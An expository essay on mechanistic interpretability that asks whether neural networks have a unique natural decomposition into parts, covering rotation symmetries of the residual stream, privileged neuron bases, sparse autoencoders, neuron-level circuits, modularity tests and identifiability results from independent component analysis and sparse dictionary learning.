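# Whether neural networks have a right decomposition into parts, and how to tell

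## What it means to divide a network into parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the outputs are good. Because nobody writes the rules the network follows, people have to work out afterwards what the numbers jointly do. Each step of the arithmetic is simple and easy to inspect, but there are far too many steps for a list of them to explain the network. Researchers therefore break the network into parts and study those one at a time, but they disagree on how to choose the parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest attempts to divide a network, still starts by acknowledging that the best division is not obvious.

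### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using other numbers called weights (or parameters), and outputs a new list. The weights stay fixed after training. The numbers that pass through the layers, called activations, depend on the input.

The layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, share a running sum, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The sum starts as the embedding, a list of numbers that represents the current token (a word or a piece of one). Each layer computes something from the sum and adds the result back in, which is usually described as reading from the stream and writing to it. A final set of weights, the unembedding, turns the sum into a score for every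 possible next token.

Real residual streams hold hundreds or tens of thousands of numbers. Suppose one holds two, *a* and *b*, and the current token has the embedding (1, −1). A single layer follows, with two neurons. Neuron 1 computes 2*a* + *b*, neuron 2 computes *a* + 2*b*, and both replace a negative result with zero, an operation that goes by the name of ReLU. Neuron 1 comes out at 1. Neuron 2 comes out at −1, which becomes 0. Neuron 1 adds (2, 2) times its activation to the stream, and neuron 2 adds (1, 0) times its own, which here is nothing. The stream now holds (1, −1) + (2, 2) = (3, 1). Let there be two candidates for the next token, one with the score *a* + *b* and the other with the score *a* − *b*. They get 4 and 2, so the network predicts the former. (A real transformer also has attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.)

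Setting neuron 1 to zero by hand keeps the stream at (1, −1), changes the scores to 0 and 2, and flips the prediction. Removing or weakening a unit to see how the output changes is called ablation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, treats ablation as a special case of causal intervention, in which a researcher overwrites an internal value and watches the effect. Ablating neuron 2 on this token does nothing, since it was already at zero. On a token with the embedding (−1, 1), neuron 1 is at zero instead, and ablating neuron 2 lowers both scores by 1, from 1 and −1 to 0 and −2, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

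### Two forms of decomposition

The final activation (3, 1) can be written as a sum of parts in more than one way. Splitting it by coordinate gives 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). It also equals 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), which separates what the layer added from what the embedding supplied. Both sums are exact. Treating the activation as a single part, 1 × (3, 1), is also exact but not useful.

The general form for activations is

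x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b + e

where x is the activation vector, each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that direction on the present input, b is a constant offset and e is the error, that is, whatever the parts fail to reproduce. The strengths change with the input but the directions do not. That restriction gives the formula what force it has, and a long enough list of directions weakens it again: Sharkey and colleagues note that in the limit one could assign a direction to every single datapoint, which would reproduce everything and explain nothing.

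The other form divides the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, string all of a network's weights together into one long vector θ and look for vectors of the same length that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Each P is a parameter component, and the proposal is that each component is a mechanism, meaning a part of the network's computation rather than a part of what it represents. In their example, a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may belong to many neurons in several layers, but a single vector in the space of all weights would still implement the fact. Because a full-length vector for every component would take too much memory, Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which they can then group into components. Each subcomponent picks up one direction in its input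 and produces one direction in its output.

The small network's weights can be split into rank-one pieces that add up to the original in more than one way. Its two neurons read the stream through a grid of weights with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). One split goes neuron by neuron, with one row in each piece. Another uses a grid with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), which responds to the sum of the stream's two numbers, and a grid with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which responds to their difference. Counting the pieces needed on a given input distinguishes these splits on some tokens but not others. On the token (1, −1), both splits need just one piece. Neuron 2's row can be removed from the first, and the sum piece can be removed from the second because 1 and −1 cancel. On (1, 1), the second split needs only the sum piece, while the neuron-by-neuron split needs both rows.

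Components that add up exactly to a network's parameters θ are easy to construct, as Braun and colleagues show with a deliberately contrived example. They take specialist networks that can each do one of the target network's tasks, but in ways unrelated to how the target does it. The specialists' weights are all the components but one, and the last component is θ minus their sum. On each input, a single specialist is enough to match the target's performance. A neuron-by-neuron account is better, because it at least accurately describes what the network does, but Braun and colleagues reject it as needlessly long and as failing to follow the network's deeper structure. So a decomposition has to reproduce the network, exactly or nearly, and also meet some further requirement, but researchers disagree about what that requirement is.

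### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons were the obvious parts to start with, but many of them turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Describing such a neuron requires listing everything it responds to, and it is hard to know when the list is complete.

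*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives three explanations for why one neuron can respond to several unrelated features, where a feature is a property of the input that the network is presumed to represent. The network may give each feature its own direction, at right angles to the others, without aligning those directions with the neurons. Noise during training, such as randomly switching off neurons, may spread one feature over several neurons. Or the network may represent more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called the superposition hypothesis. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

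A toy model that Bereska and Gavves reproduce shows the trade-off in superposition. The model compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then reconstructs the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With five features and two dimensions, the five directions can be spaced evenly around a circle. If one feature is present at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along its two neighbours, and −0.81 along the two far directions. An offset b of −0.31 and the ReLU together remove every reading but the correct one, which shrinks to 0.69 but can be restored with slightly larger weights. If two features are present with an absent one between them, the reconstruction fails. The two true readings fall to 0.19 and are removed by the offset and ReLU, while the absent feature's reading of 0.62 survives. Superposition therefore helps only when features are sparse, so that few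 occur at once. For real networks it remains a hypothesis, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) presents it as one hypothesised cause of polysemanticity.

If it is right, researchers need a tool that can find more directions than there are dimensions. Older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot do that. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) can. It is a small network that somebody trains on the activations of the network under study, and it has two halves:

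encoder: f = σ(Ax + c)

decoder: x̂ = Df + b

Here A and D are matrices of learned weights, c and b are offsets, and σ is a function such as ReLU that keeps the strengths in f from going negative and leaves many of them at zero. The columns of D are the directions d of the general formula, and together they make up the dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Much of the literature calls latents "features" as well, which invites confusion, since a latent may or may not match any feature of the network. Training lowers the loss

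‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

in which the reconstruction term measures the error and the sparsity term S grows as more latents are active or as their strengths rise. The two pull against each other, and the number λ sets the exchange rate between them. Researchers choose λ. They also choose the size of the dictionary.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer. By Anthropic's account, the SAE decomposed the layer's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In a blind test, a human evaluator scored the latents as far more interpretable than the neurons. This was real progress on polysemanticity, but the number of latents, which the same account calls a "knob" for the resolution at which one sees the model, has no obvious correct value. The error term can also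 be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering, whether of a network, an engine or a piece of software, into three steps. Decomposition means breaking the object into simpler parts. Description means proposing what each part does and how the parts interact. Validation means testing those proposals, for instance by predicting the effect of ablating a part. If the predictions fail, researchers have to improve the decomposition or the descriptions.

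A description is about a unit, and the usual tests manipulate that same unit. When a prediction fails, the description of a good unit may be wrong, or the unit may never have been a single thing, and the failure alone does not show which. A convincing description also does not establish that the unit is a good one. Researchers often describe a unit by looking for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this often yields plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. An error in the decomposition can therefore go unnoticed during description and then be mistaken for a different kind of error during validation.

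Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares reverse engineering a neural network to reverse engineering compiled software. Weights are like a program's instructions, and activations are like its memory. An instruction such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are, so a reverse engineer must first segment the memory into variables. If a boundary cuts through the middle of a stored number, every later statement about either half will be strained, however carefully one tests it. The comparison makes networks look easier to divide than they may be, because people write programs, usually with variables, whereas training produces a network's weights.

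### Existence, uniqueness and recognition

People who discuss "the right decomposition" tend to conflate three questions: whether a network has natural parts at all, whether there is only one set of them, and whether anyone could recognise them.

Most of this work assumes that the parts exist, and the more careful authors say so. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms to the same degree on every input. If it did, they argue, nobody could divide it into separable functional units. They add in a footnote that one would first have to accept, philosophically, that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

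A network could have natural parts without having a unique set of them, since several sets could be equally good. Braun and colleagues do not assume uniqueness when they discuss what their method could recover *if* networks consist of a unique set of mechanisms.

Recognizing the right parts requires a test. Without one, the parts could exist and be unique but still be impossible to tell from imitations. Olah's example compares a detector for cars with a detector for cars and cats. The first seems to track something in the world, while the second looks like an arbitrary mixture. Yet both are functions of the input, so defining a feature as any function of the input gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Sharkey and colleagues report that there is still no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

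It matters which question a piece of evidence addresses. If two SAEs trained on the same activations return different dictionaries, the network may have no natural parts, several good sets of parts, or exactly one set that the tool is bad at finding. Agreement would be encouraging, but it could also come from a bias that both runs share.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call the ideal set of units canonical, meaning that it is unique, complete (it includes every necessary feature) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). For example, factoring 12 as 3 × 4 is complete but not atomic, since 4 divides further, while 2 × 2 × 3 is both. The factorization of a whole number into primes is also unique, but complete and atomic parts need not be unique in general. Among numbers of the form *p* + *q*√−5, with *p* and *q*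 integers, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of those four factors divides further. In Leask and colleagues' experiments, SAE dictionaries fell short on both completeness and atomicity. They say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and some researchers doubt that a network must have a single right decomposition at all. The proposed criteria for choosing among decompositions are the network's architecture, the sparsity of the parts, their stability when the dictionary size or random seed changes, the effects of ablating pieces of the weights, the length of the resulting description, causal intervention, and the recovery of a known algorithm.

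## Neurons, attention heads and directions: what the architecture fixes

A network is already divided into neurons, attention heads and layers. Using these as the units takes no extra work and reproduces the network exactly. But engineers chose this layout because it trains well and runs fast, so it may or may not be useful for explaining the network. If a space has a symmetry that lets us change its axes without changing any output, we can't use the outputs to justify choosing one set of axes over another.

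### Rotating the residual stream

Suppose a layer reads the stream x through a matrix W_in, applies some function g, and writes the result back through W_out. Attention layers also read and write through matrices, so g can stand for them too. Choose any rotation R and build a second network. In it, the embedding and every W_out get an extra R on the left, while every W_in and the unembedding get R⁻¹ on the right. Where the old stream is x, the new one is Rx, and after the layer it is

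Rx + R·W_out·g(W_in·R⁻¹·Rx) = R(x + W_out·g(W_in·x))

which is the old stream again, rotated. At the end, the unembedding's R⁻¹ cancels the R. The two networks give identical scores on every input.

The network with two numbers in its stream took the embedding (1, −1) to (3, 1) and gave the scores 4 and 2. Rotating the embedding and all the weight vectors by 45 degrees changes the embedding to (1.41, 0). Neuron 1 now reads through (0.71, 2.12) instead of (2, 1), still outputs 1, and writes (0, 2.83) instead of (2, 2). The stream ends at (1.41, 2.83). The weights for the two scores change from (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), so the scores are still 4 and 2. Each score now depends on a single coordinate. Someone who saw this version first might conclude that each coordinate stands for one candidate token, but they would have no reason to conclude that from the original, which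 computes the same function.

The symmetry removes the reason to treat the stream's coordinate axes as special. We can still ask which directions matter, as long as the answer depends on what the layers read and write and not on how the coordinates are numbered. For example, the direction that the first score reads was (1, 1) before the rotation and (0, 1.41) after it, but it has the same function in both networks.

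*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that the argument holds for any invertible matrix, not just a rotation. Such a matrix can stretch the space so that perpendicular directions are no longer perpendicular, so the architecture doesn't fix which directions are at right angles either.

Normalisation complicates this because real transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it. The common LayerNorm subtracts the average of all the coordinates from each one, divides by their spread, and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. Subtracting the average makes (1, 1, …, 1) a special direction. The learned factors are also tied to particular coordinates, although one can merge them into the weights that read the result. The version of RMSNorm that Elhage and colleagues use only divides by the root mean square and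 applies one shared factor. The rescaling factor then depends only on the length of x, which rotations preserve but stretches do not, so the symmetry shrinks from all invertible matrices to rotations. They tested this on a trained model by multiplying a random rotation into every matrix. The test loss, about 3.02, changed far less than it does between random seeds.

### What a ReLU rules out

Neurons are inside the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, between W_in and W_out. The symmetry argument fails there because rotating the activations before ReLU and back afterwards changes what the layer computes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

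To see which changes of axes a ReLU does tolerate, let an invertible matrix M mix the neurons beforehand and ask for some matrix M′ such that ReLU(Mh) = M′·ReLU(h) for every h. Write eᵢ for the vector with 1 on neuron i and 0 elsewhere. Three choices of h settle the matter:

- With h = −eᵢ the right-hand side is zero, so column i of M has no negative entries.
- With h = eᵢ it follows that M and M′ have the same column i.
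- With h = eᵢ − eⱼ the right-hand side is column i of M, while each row on the left gives the entry in column i minus the entry in column j, or zero if that is negative. The two sides agree only if column j is zero wherever column i is positive.

Each row of M therefore has exactly one positive entry and zeros everywhere else, so M can only reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a positive number. The multiplication is harmless because dividing what the neuron writes by the same number cancels it. For example, if we double neuron 1's reading weights to (4, 2) and halve what it writes to (1, 1), its activation on the same token is 2 and it still adds (2, 2) to the stream.

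Other activation functions allow slightly different changes to the weights without changing what the network computes. With tanh, neurons can be reordered and their signs flipped. In the gated MLP layers of Llama models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums of its inputs, only one of which goes through a nonlinearity. Flipping the signs of the other sum and the neuron's output weights together leaves the result unchanged, so a negative activation may mean as much as a positive one.

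The proof requires agreement on *every* h, which may be stricter than necessary for a trained network. If a group of neurons stays positive on all the inputs the network receives, the ReLU leaves their values unchanged, and one could rotate that group freely without changing the network's output on those inputs.

### Special axes and meaningful units

Axes that can't be rotated without changing what the layer computes form a privileged basis. The usual definition adds that the architecture encourages features to line up with those axes, but that is an empirical claim, which the proof doesn't support. The neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars lies on a privileged axis, yet it is hard to say that it represents a single feature.

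Early studies of vision networks gave conflicting evidence on whether individual units are more meaningful than other directions in a layer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated single units and those that most strongly activated random directions in the same layer. The images for a random direction had about as much in common as the images for a unit, and they concluded that meaning belongs to the space as a whole more than to its individual units. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues compared units' activations with images in which people had labelled objects, parts and textures, and counted the units that matched a label. The count fell when they rotated the layer's axes, which keeps all of its information.

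The results can be reconciled. Top images often suggest a theme even for arbitrary directions, so Szegedy's comparison could easily miss a real difference between units and those directions. Bau's count is less likely to produce matches by chance, but it covers only the concepts on a list. It supports a tendency for units to line up with concepts, though many units may still match none.

### Preferred axes without a functional reason

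The residual stream should show no such tendency, but in large transformers some of its coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues investigated why. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, a large one would contribute roughly 1/√*d* of its size to each of the *d* coordinates.

"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" reports that in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with outliers. It also reports kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are without relying on a threshold for outliers. Coordinates in a space without preferred axes should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

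LayerNorm could have caused the heavy tails, but models with RMSNorm, which does not depend on the choice of axes, had tails at least as heavy. To test whether rounding error was the cause, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and all the layers. The model learned as well as the ordinary one, but its stream had a kurtosis of 3 and the heavy tails appeared on the layers' side of the rotation, which was evidence against rounding error in the stream. When every read and every write had a different rotation, the tails nearly vanished and the model still learned as well. They provisionally concluded that the cause was the optimiser, Adam, which turns gradients into weight updates. Adam rescales the update for each weight separately, so it treats the axes in which the weights are stored differently from other directions.

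Caples and Neuhaus made the missing comparison in a forum post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, whose steps do not depend on the choice of axes. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call this conclusive, and it is at least very clear for one small model, though they say they do not know how Adam produces the alignment.

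A coordinate that stands out in the residual stream may therefore reflect the training method, and the network could do the same job without it. Heavy-tailed activations along an axis show that the axis is special, but they don't show whether it means anything.

Researchers can also deliberately train a network so that its axes are special. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which the vast majority of weights are zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the stream. A rotation would fill in the zeros, so the constraint breaks the symmetry. In the parts of these models that handle a set of hand-crafted tasks, neurons and stream coordinates often match natural concepts. Making the weights sparser reduces capability somewhat. And because these networks were trained to have readable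 axes, they are weak evidence about networks trained without that constraint.

### Small circuits of neurons in a language model

For ordinary language models, polysemantic neurons had led most researchers to prefer SAEs to the neuron basis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the comparison was unfair because earlier work had taken the MLP layer's output as its "neurons". W_out has already mapped that output into the coordinates of the residual stream, and there is no particular reason to treat those coordinates as units. The activations just before W_out do have a privileged basis.

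The main test used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences where a verb must agree with its subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which takes "have" rather than "has". A circuit here is a set of units that is supposed to produce the behaviour. Arora and colleagues scored units on 300 pairs of sentences, took the highest scorers as the circuit, and evaluated it on 40 other pairs. They ablated units by replacing each activation with its average over the dataset, and measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. Faithfulness is the share of that gap that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Completeness is the share that remains when only the circuit is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

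Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. With the standard way of scoring units, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than SAE circuits. A better scoring method, which treats the network's nonlinear steps as linear around the current input, made neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits. In a model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Results were similar in two Gemma 2 models, where neurons came close to SAEs.

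Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The automatic method returned 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, multiplying the activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer in the way the group's label suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, produced the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

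This is good evidence that the neuron basis is no worse than an SAE for locating a narrow behaviour, and it removes one of the main reasons for preferring learned dictionaries by default. It is weaker evidence that a neuron is a natural part. Faithfulness and completeness are measured only on verb agreement, so a circuit of 200 neurons could score perfectly even if every neuron in it also did several other jobs. The descriptions of individual neurons suggest that some do. The highest-scoring neuron on the subject noun has an automatic label about the Portuguese word "podem". On closer reading, Arora and colleagues found that its activation is negative on plural subjects in English and positive, less cleanly, on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. All of these cases involve plurality, but it would be generous to call them one feature. The 23 neurons in the Texas circuit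 were also selected from 257 because their descriptions were meaningful.

It would help to check that damaging the circuit leaves everything else intact. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on ResNet-50, a vision network, in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They computed how much each channel (a neuron repeated across the positions of an image) contributed to the network's top score on 50,000 images, then trained an SAE on those contributions to find groups of channels that act together. The groups tracked image classes better than single channels did, although the training used no class labels. For the class "black widow", ablating 2 per cent of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching groups, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Here the neuron axes are useful,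 but a single neuron is too small a unit. The groups come from a learned dictionary, so finding them involves the same choices as learning any such dictionary.

### Modules that no set of neurons matches

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define a module by selective damage. They borrow the idea of a double dissociation from neuroscience, in which one injury impairs function A and spares B, while another does the reverse. Their method multiplies a layer's activations by a matrix Q and splits the result into a block for A, a block for B and a remainder. Q can be restricted to reordering the neurons, restricted to rotating the space, or allowed to be any invertible matrix within a limit on how unevenly it stretches. They train Q so that each block is enough for its own task. They ablate a block by setting it to zero and mapping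 the result back with Q⁻¹.

Their score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, with a floor at zero. Ten small recurrent networks had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue, and their accuracy was about 87 per cent on both tasks. Ablating the motion block lowered motion accuracy by 36.4 points and colour accuracy by 3.6. Ablating the colour block lowered colour accuracy by 31.4 points and motion accuracy by 2.6. The score is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Another set of networks learned 11 tasks at once, and the table compares two tasks that share no computation: responding opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli.

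| Network (256 units) | Groups of neurons | After a rotation | After any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks, softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 11 tasks, tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Motion or colour, tanh | near 0 | near 0 | 0.28 |

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU. Both softplus and tanh act on each unit separately, so the neuron axes are privileged in all of these networks. Yet groups of neurons separate the tasks only in the softplus networks. For the tanh network in the second row, a search for the best possible grouping of neurons raised the score from 0.00 to just 0.08, so its privileged axes clearly do not mark its functional parts.

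The split depends on something in the network and is not just a result of Q's flexibility. Saha and colleagues tested this in the motion-and-colour networks. Random matrices that stretched the space exactly as much as the learned ones scored 0.0009 on average, and matrices trained on shuffled targets scored 0.010. In the 11-task networks, pairs of tasks that share a computation never scored above 0.052, even with the most favourable settings.

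The abstract extends the claim of dissociation under ablation to vision and language models, but the experiments on those models involved no ablation. They tested whether the nearest neighbours of an image or sentence within each block shared the image's content or style, or the sentence's meaning or syntax. In the vision model Swin-Base, neighbours in the style block were 1.1 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours in the content block when Q could only reorder neurons, 7.2 times as likely when Q was a rotation, and 16.1 times as likely when Q could be any invertible map. ResNets were an exception, with weak results for style throughout. This is evidence about where information is located, but a network can contain information without using it. In the motion-and-colour networks, for example, a single axis fitted to predict the motion signal did so well (R² = 0.77), but ablating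 it changed accuracy by less than half a point.

The positive results are also limited because the experimenters choose A and B in advance, and the method looks for a way to separate them. Within a block of, say, 15 dimensions, any invertible remixing leaves the ablation unchanged, so the old symmetry returns and no set of axes is better than another. Saha and colleagues recover a pair of subspaces, which are much coarser than the atomic units that a canonical decomposition would need.

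Their result and that of Arora and colleagues do not really conflict, because a small set of neurons can be enough for one behaviour without being reserved for it. The activation function also seems to matter a good deal, and Llama's gated layers are not tanh networks. Recurrent networks with 256 units are also very different from both Gemma and Llama. Whether 200 agreement neurons would pass a test of double dissociation is an open question, but the test seems fairly easy to run.

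### Attention heads

An attention head is a bigger block than a neuron. It gives each token so far a weight, and these weights, its attention pattern, are positive and sum to 1. It then reads a short vector from each token, averages the vectors using the pattern, and writes the result to the stream. What it writes is

W_O·(A₁·W_V·x₁ + A₂·W_V·x₂ + …)

where A₁, A₂ and so on are the attention weights, x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens' streams, W_V reads and W_O writes. Since W_V and W_O act only through their product, one can slip any invertible matrix in after W_V and its inverse in before W_O without changing anything. The coordinates inside a head are therefore as arbitrary as those of the stream. The boundaries between heads are another matter. Each head computes its own pattern, and mixing the vectors of two heads would change the output unless their patterns happened to coincide. So the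 architecture picks out the head as a block and leaves open how to divide what is inside it.

A block of that size, often 64 or 128 dimensions, can support many roles. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane and colleagues examined every head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90 per cent have several unrelated roles. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the estimate relies on SAE latents and on human judgement about what counts as unrelated.

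Heads can still be useful for locating a behaviour. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses whole heads and whole MLP layers as the units of a circuit. On Llama 3.1, the scoring method of Arora and colleagues found circuits whose faithfulness differed from 1 by 0.08 on average, over five tasks and a range of circuit sizes, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. But a faithful circuit can include polysemantic heads as easily as polysemantic neurons. A head may also be too small a unit, since some of the weight subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues find span several heads.

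## When sparsity determines the parts

The architecture does not determine preferred axes for the residual stream, but the activations may. If each activation is a sum of hidden sources with the right statistical properties, there is only one way to decompose the activations into these sources. SAEs rely on one such property, sparsity, which means that only a few sources are active on any input. The parts are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, up to trivial changes such as reordering. Statisticians have known for decades when this holds, but the activations of a language model do not obviously meet the conditions of their theorems.

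### Independent sources

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data have the form

x = As + μ

where the columns of A are fixed directions, s holds the strengths of the sources and μ is a constant offset. This is the general formula for decomposing activations, without the error term. ICA adds the assumption that the sources are statistically independent. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, lists the changes that no data can rule out: reordering the sources, rescaling a source and its direction in opposite ways, and moving a constant from a source into the offset. These are harmless.

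Gaussian sources, whose values follow a bell curve, bring a far worse ambiguity. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and define

t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Both t₁ and t₂ also have variance 1. They are uncorrelated and jointly Gaussian, so they are independent. They therefore have the same joint distribution as s₁ and s₂, as does every other rotation of the sources. A scatter plot of the sources is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so collecting more data won't reveal the original axes.

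If s₁ and s₂ are instead uniform between −1 and 1, the cloud is a square. After the same rotation, t₁ can be as large as 1.41, but only when s₁ and s₂ are both 1, which forces t₂ to be 0. The rotated pair is still uncorrelated but no longer independent, so only the original axes satisfy the assumption. Comon proved in 1994 that, with as many sources as observed dimensions and an invertible A, the sources are identifiable if and only if at most one of them is Gaussian, as Wang and Seigal explain in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024). *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains the intuition: a sum of independent variables is, loosely, more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so one can find the sources by looking for the least Gaussian directions. A source that is usually zero and occasionally large is very far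 from Gaussian, which is encouraging for SAEs.

Superposition requires more sources than dimensions. Even then, the directions are identifiable if no source is Gaussian and no two directions lie on the same line. A single Gaussian source can make them unidentifiable. Wang and Seigal give an example with three sources in two dimensions, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the third source is Gaussian. For suitable distributions of the other two, a Gaussian source along (1, 2) would produce exactly the same data. But for almost all sets of directions in *n* dimensions, the directions are still identifiable with one Gaussian source if there are at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 sources in total. For GPT-2 Small's stream, which has 768 dimensions, the limit is 294,528 sources.

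Even if we know every direction, infinitely many combinations of strengths add up to the same x when there are more directions than dimensions. An SAE uses sparsity to choose among them.

### Sparse sources

Sparse dictionary learning limits the number of active sources instead of assuming that the sources are independent. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, study data of the form y = Aa, where the dictionary A has *m* columns and each code a is *k*-sparse, meaning that it has at most *k* nonzero entries. They require that no two *k*-sparse codes give the same y, or equivalently that any 2*k* columns of A are linearly independent. They prove that, given enough suitable samples, any other dictionary with *m* columns that reproduces the data with *k*-sparse codes is the same as A up to the order and scale of its columns,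 whichever algorithm found it.

When *k* = 1, only one source is active at a time, so all the data lie on *m* lines through the origin, each along a column of A. When *k* = 2, the data lie on planes, one for each pair of sources. The plane for sources 1 and 2 meets the plane for sources 1 and 3 in a line along source 1's column. The proof for larger *k* works the same way, by intersecting the spaces that different sets of sources span.

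This is exactly the kind of guarantee that would make SAE latents the right parts, so it is worth checking its conditions against a real model:

- **Exact reconstruction.** The theorem assumes no error term. Hillar and Sommer cite experiments in which noisy data gave the same result, but they leave the noisy version of the theorem open. Forré proves that ICA can tolerate Gaussian noise if no source has a Gaussian part that one could split off, but only when the directions are linearly independent, which rules out superposition.
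- **Every combination of sources.** Samples must cover every set of *k* sources, with *k* + 1 random samples for each set in the more economical version. For 50 sources with 11 active, that comes to about 448 billion samples. For 16,384 sources with 59 active, which are typical figures for an SAE, there are about 10¹⁶⁸ sets. These numbers are sufficient, not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer expect that far less data will usually do. But many sets never occur at any sample size. No token is both a digit and a letter, and no token is "short" without starting with S.
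- **A known size and sparsity.** The theorem compares A only with other dictionaries that have *m* columns and *k*-sparse codes. It does not say which *m* and *k* are right.

The theorem also does not establish whether training will find the solution. A problem can have a unique solution that a poor optimiser fails to reach.

### Different sources behind the same data

Linearity matters here at least as much as sparsity. Researchers who try to learn "disentangled" representations want each learned variable to track one factor behind the data, such as the position or colour of an object in an image. The mapping from factors to images can be any function, linear or not. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that learning such variables from images alone is impossible without further assumptions.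 For any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, yet every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. Both z and f(z) can therefore explain the same images, and a method given only images cannot choose between them.

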